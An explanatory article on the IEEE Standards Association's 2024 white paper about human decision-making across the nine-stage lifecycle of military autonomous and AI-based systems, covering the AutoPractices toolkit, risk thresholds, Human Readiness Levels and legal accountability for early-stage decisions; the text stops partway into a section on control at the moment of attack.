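# The IEEE Standards Association's 2024 framework for human decision-making across the life of autonomous defence systems

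## What is the framework, whom is it for, and how does it differ from the 2021 report?

IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* is a white paper about the people who make decisions about military systems with autonomous or AI-based functions, from the first discussions about having a system to its retirement. IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional association that develops technical standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA). A research group under IEEE SA wrote the paper and published it on 4 October 2024. The group split the life of a system into nine stages and named five kinds of work, such as risk assessment, that people should repeat throughout.

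The group was responding to a debate on autonomous weapons that usually starts from the moment of attack. Diplomats have discussed these weapons since the mid-2010s, at first only within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, Conn and Bode (2025), two of the white paper's co-authors, write that people usually imagine a system that mistakes a civilian for a target and attacks, then ask who is responsible. The person at the controls may have had only seconds to intervene. There may even be nobody at the controls, because armed forces want these systems partly for places where communications fail and nobody could recall one or stop an attack. But people had already spent years making decisions about the system as they set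 its requirements, designed it, tested it and bought it.

Conn and Bode grant that negotiators increasingly acknowledge this, but object that the earlier decisions are mentioned without detail. They cite the "Iceberg", a 2020 infographic from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, as one of the most detailed accounts of human decision-making over a system's life. Even the Iceberg begins when political leaders consider using a system that already exists.

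Some later writing still places accountability on the end user. In a US military monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes four pillars for the use of lethal autonomous weapons (certification, authority, restrictions and accountability) and holds the operators who authorise a mission accountable. This focus is natural because Deveraux set out to fill a gap in American policy on the weapons' use, and one monograph does not establish a trend. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), by Elke Schwarz, Ingvild Bode and others, was written just before UN consultations in Geneva in June 2026. It finds that the word "lifecycle" has spread widely, but that the debate in general still treats accountability as a matter for the end user. Bode helped to lead the group behind the framework, so this is partly an interested party's reading of the debate.

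### The terms

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". States have never agreed on a definition. The ICRC reported the lack of one in 2014, and in 2025 Conn and Bode still called the definitions fuzzy.

The usual definitions of autonomous weapons are too broad. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, note that most also fit some existing weapons that states already treat as legal. Air defence systems are probably the clearest example. In automatic mode, they can detect a target and fire on it with no further human input. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, according to figures that Conn and Bode cite.

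The definition is also too narrow. A *decision-support system* analyses data or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon. Conn and colleagues argue that its use may still lead to many more civilian deaths, and that regulators who look only for "lethal autonomous weapons systems" will overlook it. The white paper uses a broader term, *autonomous and intelligent system* (AIS), for any system with autonomous or AI-based functions, armed or not. Conn and Bode adopt this term so they can also discuss decision support, logistics and cyber operations, which the international debate has increasingly covered since 2022.

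*International humanitarian law* governs conduct in armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* identifies three of its principles as the most relevant to autonomous weapons. Distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify a target and spare civilians. All three require judgements about a particular place and time, which is one reason the debate keeps returning to the moment of use.

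Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state party to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies while the state is studying or developing the weapon, but in practice the *Article 36 review* tends to come late in acquisition, too late for lawyers and designers to discuss and revise the design.

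Article 36 requires a legal conclusion, and testing supplies much of the evidence for it. Conn and Bode overstate the requirement when they describe the article as mandating weapons testing to ensure predictability. The distinction matters because the lawyers who carry out the review are usually not the engineers who run the tests, so they depend on tests that somebody else designed.

*Human control* is the loosest term. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* collects several official wordings. A UN group of governmental experts agreed that the human element is important and asked for clarification of the type and degree of interaction it requires. The US Department of Defense wants designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Blueprint from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military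 Domain (REAIM), an intergovernmental series that began in The Hague in 2023, refers to "appropriate levels of human control", and British policy refers to an "appropriate form of human involvement". The last three wordings all rely on the word "appropriate" and don't specify how much judgment, control or involvement is needed.

Conn and Bode criticise the common picture of control as a line from manual operation to full autonomy, mainly because it leaves out time. People do everything by hand at the earliest stages of a system's life, and the autonomy comes later. Conn and Bode also observe that practically no weapon sits at either end of the line, since even a person with a gun has no control over the bullet once it has left the chamber.

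Responsibility means having a duty or a part in a decision, and accountability means having to answer for it and bear the consequences. Conn and Bode use *responsibility* in a narrower legal sense, for a state's wrongful acts and an individual's war crimes. They add that speakers in the international debate often use the two words interchangeably, perhaps because the distinction is hard to translate into French, German or Mandarin.

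### The authors and the status of the paper

The authors worked in a research group that Ariel Conn leads at IEEE SA, on "Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems" (the exact name varies by source). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), in its *GC REAIM Expert* profile, describes Conn as a writer and consultant on scientific and governance questions, with degrees in English, physics and geophysics. She has also given public statements on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, according to GESDA's *Ariel Conn* profile. Ingvild Bode, whom HCSS lists as co-chair, is an international relations scholar at the University of Southern Denmark. She led a five-year project, funded by the European Research Council, on how practices around autonomous weapons change international norms. Sten Allik is the first listed author, so some writers cite the paper as "Allik et al." Conn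 and Bode describe the group's members as experts from diverse fields.

The paper is free to download and runs to 63 pages. It is a white paper, not a standard, though readers could easily mistake it for one because it carries the IEEE name and a commercial catalogue of standards lists it as "active". The catalogue's field for the standard number contains only the words "IEEE White paper".

An IEEE standard needs a project authorised by the IEEE SA Standards Board and approval of the finished text. It becomes inactive after ten years unless somebody has revised it. The IEEE page for the research group lists only the white paper, with no active standards project or approved standard, so nobody can certify a weapon, a company or an army against the framework. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, described on its *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* page, certifies the ethics of such systems,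 but it is separate from the framework. When Conn and Bode recommend "adoption" of the framework, they can only mean that an organisation should take up its way of dividing the work. It is unclear how much of the framework an organisation has to follow before it may say that it has adopted it.

### The intended users

The abstract describes the framework as being for "a range of stakeholders" and doesn't list professions. Conn and Bode write that legal and political experts may know the international debate well but not how the technology works or which standards already guide engineers in the early stages. Engineers understand the technology but know less about how people will later use it, and they lack familiarity with humanitarian law. Lawyers can use the framework to find the technical decisions that have legal consequences, and engineers can use it to learn which legal questions will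 come up before the design is fixed.

The framework is also for military and political leaders, who remain responsible for decisions over the use of force. Those decisions depend on how reliable and predictable they believe a system to be, which they cannot work out for themselves at the moment of use. They need records and demonstrations from the people who researched, developed, tested and bought the system, and the framework is meant to identify those people.

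AI developers in research or at commercial companies may not know that their programs will end up in a weapon, but Conn and Bode include them among the people who may take part in the earliest decisions. They are surely the hardest readers to reach, since a programmer who does not expect to work on weapons has little reason to open a white paper on defence.

One of the three things IEEE promises these readers is a detailed way to identify the technical considerations necessary to meet legal requirements. Conn and colleagues, who build on the framework, give an example of how this could work. Suppose a developer proposes to use facial recognition for targeting. Humanitarian law protects people who are wounded or surrendering, so testers have to ask whether the software can tell that a person is out of action, which they can't infer from a high score at matching faces.

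According to the abstract, the framework is also meant to inform and guide ethical discussion. In the same example, Conn and colleagues want people at the design stage to ask whether there is any need to target individuals instead of facilities. Test results could not settle this question because it concerns the weapon's purpose, and it is best asked before anyone spends money on building the weapon.

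The last and most ambitious promise is to determine human responsibility and accountability across the entire lifecycle, which is a strong claim for a voluntary document. An organisation that follows the framework can record who decided what, and on what information, but whether a court, a ministry or a commander acts on that record depends on law and on institutions over which IEEE has no authority. Conn and Bode themselves expect that states may need new or updated legal requirements before they can hold the early decision-makers to account.

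### The two documents behind it

IEEE acknowledges two direct predecessors. The older is *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a 294-page white paper from the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. *Ethically Aligned Design* covers such technology in general and calls for social and policy guidelines to keep these systems "human-centric", so that they benefit people and the environment as well as performing their functions. It also set a clear precedent for the research group's vocabulary by referring to "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) rather than robots or weapons. The 2019 document had no more binding force than the later one. According to a notice at the front, its views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position.

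The 2021 report, *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems*, is more closely related to the framework. In 2020 IEEE SA convened an independent group of experts to consider what makes it hard to translate principles for autonomous weapons into practice. IEEE calls this a predecessor group, so the two documents come from different bodies. Conn and Bode's reference list names Bloch, Conn, Garcia, Gill, Llorens, Noorma and Roff as the report's authors, and dates it 2022, a year later than IEEE does. Conn therefore worked on both documents, but Bode was not an author of the first.

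The 2024 framework covers a wider range of systems than the 2021 report, which was about autonomous weapons. It addresses autonomous and intelligent systems "especially in the military context", including decision support and unarmed systems. The expert group had already seen a reason for a broader scope. A November 2022 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reposted by the blog technology24foryou (2022), presented the 2021 report to a general audience and likened many of its challenges to those in other fields that develop autonomous systems.

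Because of its wider scope, the framework covers some systems for which the legal requirements on users are still unclear. Article 36 is about weapons and the means and methods of warfare, and legal experts have only recently begun to extend their guidance on reviews to AI-based decision support. The framework also covers very different capabilities, including both software that plans a robot's path, which hardly anybody objects to, and software that picks out human targets by their faces. Conn and colleagues conclude that assessors should look at each autonomous capability separately and stop treating autonomous weapons as a class.

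The 2024 group also reorganised the subject by stage instead of by challenge, so each difficulty now appears at the points where somebody has to deal with it. Conn and Bode cite the 2021 report for two such difficulties. The first is the gap in understanding between professions. In the framework this becomes an ongoing activity, the transfer of responsibility, accountability and knowledge, which people have to carry out each time a system changes hands. The second is the lack of common standards for testing. Testing is the framework's fourth stage and also part of an ongoing activity, because a system that passed its tests before purchase may behave differently after a software update or in a new setting. The framework does not supply the missing standards, but a programme manager can use it to see when the lack of them will cause problems.

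The last difference is in what readers are asked to do. The *Spectrum* article invited feedback and suggested that people might look at specific technologies as they emerge and ask whether society would want a weapon with that capability, or whether somebody should act to prevent it. The 2024 framework gives readers the more administrative task of finding their own place in the life of a system, seeing which decisions fall to them, and passing on what the next people need to know. Its first stage still includes the rationale for developing a military system at all, and a government could stop there. But that is one item in the first of nine stages, and the other eight are for people who have already decided to go ahead.

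## What are the nine stages, and which human decisions belong to each?

The framework's nine stages begin before a system is built and end when its owners review, reuse or retire it. The stage names alone don't show who decides what. The Center for War Studies' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is one detailed attempt to set this out. It is a toolkit of recommended practices from the AutoPractices research project at the University of Southern Denmark. The table shows who, according to the toolkit, is likely to be mainly concerned at each stage, and how many practices it lists for that stage.

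| Stage | People mainly concerned | Practices in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before system development | Political and strategic decision-makers | 11 |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers and developers | 7 |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Military procurement officials | 3 |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Engineers, computer scientists, legal and ethical advisers | 8 |
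| 5. Considering the human: education, training and human-system integration | Officials who design military training, and the people who deliver it | 7 |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political and strategic decision-makers, military officials | 3 |
| 7. Operational-level command and control | Commanders, operators and other users | 6 (shared with stage 8) |
| 8. Tactical employment | Commanders, operators and other users | 6 (shared with stage 7) |
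| 9. Review, reuse and/or retire | Commanders who took part in earlier deployments | 4 |

Five further practices apply at every stage, which brings the total to 54. The stages come from IEEE, but the practices are the toolkit's and not the framework's own instructions. The two documents aren't independent, since Bode led the AutoPractices project and Conn was on the team.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

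The project team invited people who knew about AI in military systems, including lawyers, current and former military personnel, academics, and experts from industry and civil society. It began with an online survey and one-to-one interviews, using only open-ended questions. Participants discussed a draft of the results at two workshops in May and June 2025. Nadibaidze and Bode (2025) then set out the interim findings in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* under eight themes, such as training, testing and the chance for people to intervene. By the time the team published the toolkit in January 2026, 49 people from all regions of the world had taken part.

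This is a reasonable way to collect what experienced people recommend. It can't show that the recommendations work, because nobody compared units that follow them with units that don't. Not every participant commented on every stage, and the team says the toolkit does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

The practices are supposed to strengthen *human agency*, which the toolkit defines as a person's capacity to do three things: understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context, deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect the system's use. An operator who has five seconds to approve a target may be able to do the third, since a refusal would stop the attack, but has hardly any time to deliberate. Bode (2026), in notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, describes such cases as nominal human control, in which people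 appear to carry out legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Some participants thought the definition was mainly about the moment of use, although most of their own answers concerned the early stages.

### Stages 1 to 4: from the first idea to a tested system

Political and strategic leaders first decide whether the armed forces should have the system and, if so, what for. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists almost the same nine stages in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, without mentioning IEEE. He includes in the first stage the process for translating what soldiers need into hardware and software requirements. The toolkit adds limits on where, for how long and against what kinds of target people may use the system. If leaders leave these limits vague, the choice passes to developers, and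 the omission is hard to repair. A participant quoted by Nadibaidze and Bode pointed out that designers can build a restriction on area or type of target into the interface only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

An essay from the Hoover Institution uses the framework to argue that people have the most control during political decision-making, ideation and early research. That is true of control over what the system will be able to do. But people making decisions at these stages know almost nothing about the particular attack in which the system will be used, so their judgement can't replace that of the people who make later decisions.

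Designers, researchers and developers then turn the requirements into a system. They choose the training data and decide how the interface will present the output. Under the toolkit, they should also record the limits of the data, for instance when most of it comes from one region. Otherwise, procurement officials may buy the system for another part of the world, where operators will have no way of foreseeing its mistakes. One participant warned that flaws which nobody catches early "become baked into the system". Operators can deliberate if the interface shows them several courses of action and the data behind a suggested target, but they can only say yes or no if it steers them towards a single answer.

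Procurement officials decide whether a product meets the objectives from the first stage, and on what terms to buy it. When armed forces buy AI off the shelf, their own operators may have had no part in the design, and procurement may be the military's first chance to object. Nadibaidze and Bode report a suggestion that contracts could let users demand modifications at no extra cost if the system's behaviour drifts in a way that weakens human control. An official who signs without such a clause may leave the forces dependent on the supplier for years, and testers who later find a fault will have little leverage to get it fixed. Given how much depends on this stage, the framework's three practices for it seem rather few.

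In the fourth stage, specialists check the system. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) uses "verification" to mean checking that a system complies with its requirements, and "validation" to mean making sure that it meets the needs of customers and other stakeholders. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements were wrong. Testers decide which conditions to try and what counts as a pass. The toolkit recommends that lawyers, ethicists and operators take part in the testing, and that the tests cover how well people understand the system as well as whether it works.

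Testers also have to choose between testing each platform alone and testing the larger system. Assaad and Hepworth warn that a platform may work alone but fail as part of that system. If testers try only the individual platforms, or accept the seller's results, commanders may discover the failure during an operation. Testing may also show that the system should not be deployed, but leaders will find that hard to accept if they have already promised it to the troops.

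### Stages 5 and 6: people and politics

"Considering the human" concerns the people who will work with the system and human-system integration, the work of fitting people, equipment and procedures together. Training officials decide what operators have to practise and how much they must understand. One of the main dangers is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and miss its mistakes. The toolkit therefore includes continual practice in cross-checking outputs, exercises with ambiguous cases and outright failures, and retraining after updates.

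Poor training can undo good work from earlier stages. Developers may build an override, but operators who have never used it in an exercise are unlikely to use it in combat. Shanahan's rule is that armed forces should never use an advanced AI system for the first time in combat. Shanahan also wants programmes to give Human Readiness Levels, a scale of how ready a system is for its users, as much weight as technical readiness.

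Political and strategic considerations come sixth. Political leaders already agreed in stage 1 to have the system, but a separate stage makes sense because they were judging a system that didn't exist yet. By stage 6 they have a finished system and a particular adversary, and must decide whether to use the one against the other. The toolkit's practices for this stage concern escalation, the adversary's likely response, and the risk that leaders will resort to force more readily. All of these can change within weeks, even if the software stays the same.

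Suppose a government approves armed drones to patrol a quiet frontier and lets them return fire automatically. Five years later the neighbouring state is mobilising, and one automatic shot could start a war. Shanahan warns that systems which respond in milliseconds may bypass the slower human checks that normally prevent accidental escalation. If political leaders misjudge this risk, careful operators can't do much to prevent escalation, because the drone may have fired before they have looked at the screen.

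### Stages 7 to 9: use and review

Operational-level command and control means planning and directing a campaign, while tactical employment means using the system in a particular engagement. The Center for War Studies team treats them together because the practices overlap, but the decisions differ. An operational commander decides whether a mission falls within the circumstances the designers anticipated, and how many operators must review a target. According to Shanahan, US policy also requires commanders to know whether and how they can recall, divert or neutralise an AI weapon after launch. The operator in the engagement decides whether to accept an output, check it against other intelligence, slow down or switch the system off.

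A commander's poor decision affects the operator first. If the commander sends the system into terrain that the testers never tried, its outputs may become less reliable while the operator has no extra time to check them. Earlier design choices also affect what a hesitant person can do. Assaad and Hepworth describe an imaginary command system that takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. In a system with the opposite default, hesitation would amount to consent. Participants in AutoPractices did not want every decision slowed, and one accepted a rapid process for defence against a fast incoming threat.

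The framework's last stage includes taking a system out of service, where engineers commonly end a lifecycle, but adds review and reuse. In the toolkit's version, reviewers compare what happened with the original objectives and decide whether to keep using the system, pause it, update it or discontinue it. They may keep the hardware, or use data from operations to develop a later version. A careless review can harm later systems, because bad records from one conflict can become training data for the next. To prevent this, the toolkit calls for reviewers to record where the data came from.

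They expect this stage to concern mainly the commanders who took part in deployments. The commanders know what happened, but they would be judging their own decisions. The toolkit sensibly proposes a review panel that also includes legal, political and technical experts.

### The order of the stages

The numbers give only a rough order. In a passage that the toolkit quotes, the white paper describes some stages as "necessarily sequential" but says that many "may have significant overlap". Developers must write software before anyone can test it, and a review of use has to follow use. But training can begin during testing, and the test results should change what the trainers teach. A system already in service goes back to testing when its software is updated. One participant in AutoPractices spoke of "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, where a system collects new data and its developers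 or users train the model on it.

Schwarz, Bode and colleagues note that engineers treat the lifecycle as a linear progression with some cyclical processes inside its phases, while lawyers and social scientists often use the term to mean a continuous interaction between people, institutions and technology. The nine stages are a compromise between these views. A programme manager can schedule them, provided everyone understands that decisions can be reopened after a stage ends.

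### The five ongoing activities

The framework also contains five activities that people should repeat at each stage. Nadibaidze and Bode list them:

- evaluating concerns about law, ethics and policy
- transferring responsibility, accountability and knowledge
- considering the human, which covers teaching people to use a system and fitting the system to them
- TEVV, together with monitoring, updates to hardware or software, interoperability and maintenance
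- risk assessment

Assaad and Hepworth use three of the five in a shorter, four-stage version, and illustrate the repetition with an imaginary command system. The first risk assessment, during planning, is a forecast. The team adds each platform's technical details during design, then uses test results to correct the earlier estimates during development. Legal evaluation starts with a list of the applicable laws, regulations and policies. The designers must then check whether the rules for different domains, such as air and land, conflict, and the testers must later demonstrate compliance.

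"Considering the human" is a stage in which officials design courses and train people to use a system. It is also an activity at every stage, because everyone involved has to consider whether people will be able to work with the system. In Assaad and Hepworth's example, planners work out what training the commander, operators, maintainers, safety staff and developers will need, and testers later check whether the training was effective. If only the training officials thought about users, they would receive a finished system and have to teach people to cope with its faults.

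TEVV has the same double role. The Center for War Studies team says political and strategic considerations do too, though the closest match among the five activities is evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns.

### A risk threshold from start to finish

In the toolkit's table of practices, decisions about risk and human intervention recur through almost the whole life of a system. Before development, leaders decide how much risk they will accept and how much human intervention each level of risk requires. Developers build in the means of intervention, procurement officials and testers check them, commanders and operators use them, and reviewers compare the outcomes with the original risk assessment. Nadibaidze and Bode write that the risks can be classified as low, medium, high or untenable.

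Suppose a defence ministry wants software that recommends targets for artillery. Its leaders place any recommendation to strike near homes in the high tier, and rule that two operators must each check it against a separate source before a commander may approve it. Developers write a lock that holds back such recommendations until both operators have recorded their checks. Procurement officials confirm that the version on sale has the lock. Testers give the operators some wrong recommendations at a realistic pace and count how many they catch. In the field, the operational commander assigns enough staff for double checks, and the operators do and log them. Afterwards, a panel compares the errors with what the leaders had said they would accept, and may tighten the rule.

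Now suppose the seller has made the lock optional because other customers found it slow, and the procurement official doesn't notice. Testers will probably catch the change if they have the original requirement in writing, but they won't if they rely on the seller's results. A short-staffed commander turns the lock off, perhaps without knowing there was a reason for it, and one tired operator checks every recommendation while the leaders still believe that two people look at each one. After a strike on an occupied house, the log contains one name and no sign that a second check was necessary. The reviewers can't tell whether the threshold was too lenient or whether nobody applied it, so they may tighten a rule that was never in force.

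Even with the lock on, the double check could fail, because operators who don't know why they need it may tick both boxes without looking. Their control would then be nominal again. Bode recommends consistent documentation that passes on knowledge, concerns and risks, and channels for users to report back to people at earlier stages. According to the toolkit, documentation doesn't reduce risk by itself. In a unit that values speed above honest feedback, operators may never report that they have stopped checking.

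The toolkit's chain also has a gap at stage 6, where none of the three practices mentions the threshold. A government in a crisis may want to accept much more or much less risk than its predecessors did before development. In the artillery example, somebody would have to change the rule, alter the lock and retrain the operators. The toolkit provides for updating the risk framework in the final review, but the crisis may be over by then.

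## Can people be held responsible for decisions made long before a system is used?

In the artillery example, the only name in the log after the strike is that of a tired operator. The seller who made the lock optional and the official who didn't notice this probably did as much as the operator to cause the deaths. Conn and Bode argue that people like them should have to answer for their part.

### The case for looking further back

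States wrote humanitarian law with predictable weapons in mind. If a conventional weapon kills the wrong people, Conn and Bode assume one of three causes: somebody misused it, a developer or procurement officer let a flawed weapon into service, or physical damage made it fail. They believe it should be possible to find the person responsible in almost all such cases. That is optimistic about conventional war, but their contrast with autonomous systems only requires that the cause be traceable.

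Automation makes responsibility harder to trace. Crews using partly automated air defences have already shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. With machine learning, even the developers may be unable to predict when a system will fail.

The IEEE framework argues that people have the least direct control over a system when it is in use, because that is when it is most autonomous. During research, design, testing and procurement, people do the work themselves and can change the system or reject it. Their decisions affect how likely the system is to take a wrong action later. So if one of those decisions contributed to a bad outcome, the person who made it "could and possibly should" be accountable.

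The conclusion also assumes that control over a system and influence on the outcome are enough to make somebody answerable. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), which Conn and colleagues later drew on, sets a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if they knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and were free to choose it. Developers have plenty of freedom and many alternatives, but they don't know the facts of an attack that may be ten years away. Operators know more of the facts but may have only five seconds to act and one button to press. Neither group passes the test easily, which is a good reason to consider both.

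Conn and Bode say when responsibility should shift away from the operator. They ask whether the operator had enough training on the interface, could keep up with the data and understood the system's limits. If not, it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and people involved at earlier stages may have to answer instead. This is the most practical part of the argument because an investigator could check these conditions.

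Conn and Bode also want diplomats to ask what happens if a person permits a deployment that harms civilians, and who was responsible at each stage before it, rather than who is responsible if a system misidentifies a target. They concede that rewording the question may not solve the hardest problems, including how much human control is enough.

### Policy knots and Human Readiness Levels

The article's abstract recommends adopting the 2024 framework, which lists the stages and handovers at which an organisation has to name somebody. It also recommends considering "policy knots" and adopting Human Readiness Levels.

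The idea of a policy knot comes from a 2014 paper by Jackson, Gillespie and Payette on social computing. *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (2024) describes its three strands as the rules built into a computer system, the habits of the people who use it, and the laws that govern both. A knot is a point where these strands shape one another. Suppose a defence ministry buys software for surveillance only, and the designers show its output on the same map that officers use to choose targets. Officers start to rely on it when they plan strikes, even though the ministry's rule still limits the software to surveillance.

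Conn and Bode want policymakers, developers and users to stay in contact throughout a system's life so that they notice such changes and adjust the rules or the design. This is sensible but falls short of a procedure, because they don't specify who should call the meetings or what happens when the participants disagree.

Human Readiness Levels are much more definite. They run from 1 to 9 and are modelled on the Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA created to track the maturity of a technology. Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, list what each level requires:

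- **Levels 1 to 3:** The team studies how people are likely to use the technology and writes requirements to suit them.
- **Levels 4 to 6:** The team tests design ideas in the laboratory, then lets users from outside the design team try prototypes, and finally tests a working prototype across the full range of tasks.
- **Levels 7 to 9:** Representative users test the system itself, first in development and then in its finished form. It reaches level 9 only after successful use in operations, with continued monitoring of how people perform with it.

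Specialists on the development team answer a set of questions, give a human readiness rating and explain it. Managers see this rating beside the technical readiness rating when they make major decisions. In one example from Handley and colleagues, human readiness is five levels behind technical readiness, a sign to managers that the programme is at greater risk unless they spend more on the human side. A gap can also open when a team puts an existing technology to a new use, as armed forces do when they buy commercial AI.

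*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), a US Department of Defense notice of 1 August, announced that the department had adopted the 2021 version of the scale, a standard published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). Congress had already told the department to review the standard and report the levels of all major programmes, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). HFES had campaigned for this for years.

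Conn and Bode say the adoption is meant to ensure that people have considered and tested the human component before a system moves to its next stage. The Department of Defense notice is weaker, because it presents a scale that programmes can apply but sets no minimum rating for putting a system into service. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, also points out that the standard defines the levels but not a process for generating the data behind a rating. Two contractors could therefore report the same rating based on very different evidence.

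Conn and Bode call the scale a "proven framework", but they cite only initial research to support this. A high rating also wouldn't make an attack lawful, since people can be ready to use a weapon unlawfully. The scale helps with accountability mainly because it leaves a record of the rating and the reasons for it. If a manager fields a system at level 5 and its users then make the mistakes that the specialists predicted, the manager can't easily claim that nobody foresaw them.

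### A duty for everyone in the chain

Walker-Munro and Assaad go further and propose a legal duty based on Australian heavy vehicle law, which requires everyone who deals with a shipment to ensure the safety of their own activities so far as is reasonably practicable. If a lorry crashes, investigators look along the whole logistics chain for anyone who breached that duty. Those who did may face financial penalties or, in severe cases, prison.

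In military teams of people and machines, this *chain of responsibility* would begin with designers, who would have to take legal and ethical advice. Testers would have to cover every environment in which the buyer proposes to use the system, and issue a mandatory warning about any safety problem they can't fix. The contract would have to state where and for what purpose the system may operate. The maker would remain liable for defects after handing the system over to the armed forces, and the armed forces couldn't rely on the maker's tests.

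Whether a precaution is reasonably practicable depends on whether it is available, whether it suits the situation, and how much it costs compared with the risk. A programmer in an office can usually do more to reduce a risk than a soldier under fire, so the programmer has to do more to meet the same duty. An investigator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm.

Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have classed the vehicles as military. Under their model, the pilot might be partly liable for not checking the target by eye. The manufacturer might also be liable if its testing was inadequate, as might a repairer who had fitted a faulty part.

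Conn and colleagues want investigators to treat military systems the way they treat civil aircraft. They write that after a mid-air collision, investigators search the whole life of the aircraft system for the technical failures and the people responsible. The primary failure may have occurred years before the catastrophic one in flight.

The comparison works better for finding causes than for assigning blame. Under the international rules for civil aviation, safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents and leave blame and liability to separate proceedings, which encourages people to admit mistakes. Engineers and pilots might be less candid with a military investigator who was looking for both causes and culprits. In war, investigators may also be unable to reach wreckage and witnesses in enemy territory.

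### Whom the law can reach

Criminal law is poorly suited to punishing early decisions. Prosecutors in a war-crimes case have to prove that the conduct was connected to an armed conflict and, broadly, that the accused intended the crime or knew it would follow. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that international criminal law presumes a direct causal link between a person's conduct and the harm, and that a weapon that selects its own targets interrupts this link. A developer who knowingly built a tool for massacring civilians might be liable as an accomplice, but one who carelessly tested a targeting program in peacetime almost certainly wouldn't be.

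Companies are even harder to hold responsible, because humanitarian law binds the parties to a conflict and Article 36 places the duty of legal review on states. A company that sells a targeting system has no obligation of its own under that law to make the product comply with it.

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, explains that state responsibility generally requires no proof of intent or fault. Boutin argues that a state incurs responsibility even before an AI system is used if it fails to ensure, during development or procurement, that the system complies with the state's international obligations. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make reparation.

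Early decisions also help to establish that the state acted. In law, a state acts only through people. Boutin suggests that if an operator could not really influence an attack, there may be no human conduct by the operator to attribute to the state. But the earlier decision to adopt the system without checking that it was reliable can be attributed to the state instead. Other lawyers think this earlier decision isn't needed to show that the state acted, because whatever soldiers do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) likewise finds difficulties for individual responsibility, but none unique to AI for state responsibility.

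Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) warns that opaque algorithms and weak chains of decision make it extremely hard to show that a state "directed or enforced" a violation, the test the International Court of Justice applied in 1986. But that case concerned rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had supported, so the test matters when a state supplies AI weapons to an armed group, and much less when its own army uses them.

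The reply therefore works for states but only partly supports Conn and Bode's claim, which is about people. A government may pay compensation for a badly tested weapon while the official who waived the tests faces no penalty. To hold that official responsible, a country would need to put something like the chain of responsibility into its domestic law.

### When everybody contributed a little

A developer might train a system mostly on images of one region, a designer might hide its confidence scores to keep the screen tidy, a tester might run the trials in good weather, and a ministry might cut a week from the training course. Together, these choices could lead to a death that none of them would have caused alone. An AIhub article on AI agents in general uses the term "distributed causation" for harm where no single actor controlled every step that led to it. When so many people share the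 blame, it is possible that nobody will be held responsible.

Walker-Munro and Assaad answer that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. They quote a British judgment from a copyright case, which gives the example of three people who break into a house and cause damage. Each is punished separately, and each is liable for all the damage.

But the burglars had a common plan, whereas the developer and the tester may never have met, and neither wanted anybody to die. The duty of care works better than the pie analogy because it lets an investigator ask whether each person took reasonable precautions in their own work. It also protects people who couldn't have foreseen the use, such as a civilian researcher whose code ended up in a weapon. Sometimes, though, the system will kill civilians even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and then only the state can be held responsible.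 Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge a related "state of the art" defence for defects that no reasonably practicable test could have found at the time.

A longer list of responsible people may also give each of them more people to blame. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes asking whether a technology will increase or reduce how far anyone in the organisation is held accountable. Conn and Bode want someone at each stage to be responsible and accountable, which should help, but only if that person has the authority to refuse. If a test manager can't delay a weapon, for example, holding them responsible for it just makes them a scapegoat.

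### Control at the moment of attack

Campaigners for new rules on autonomous weapons may worry that this attention to early stages is too lenient on governments. A ministry could cite its careful design reviews to argue that it no longer needs a person to judge each use of force.

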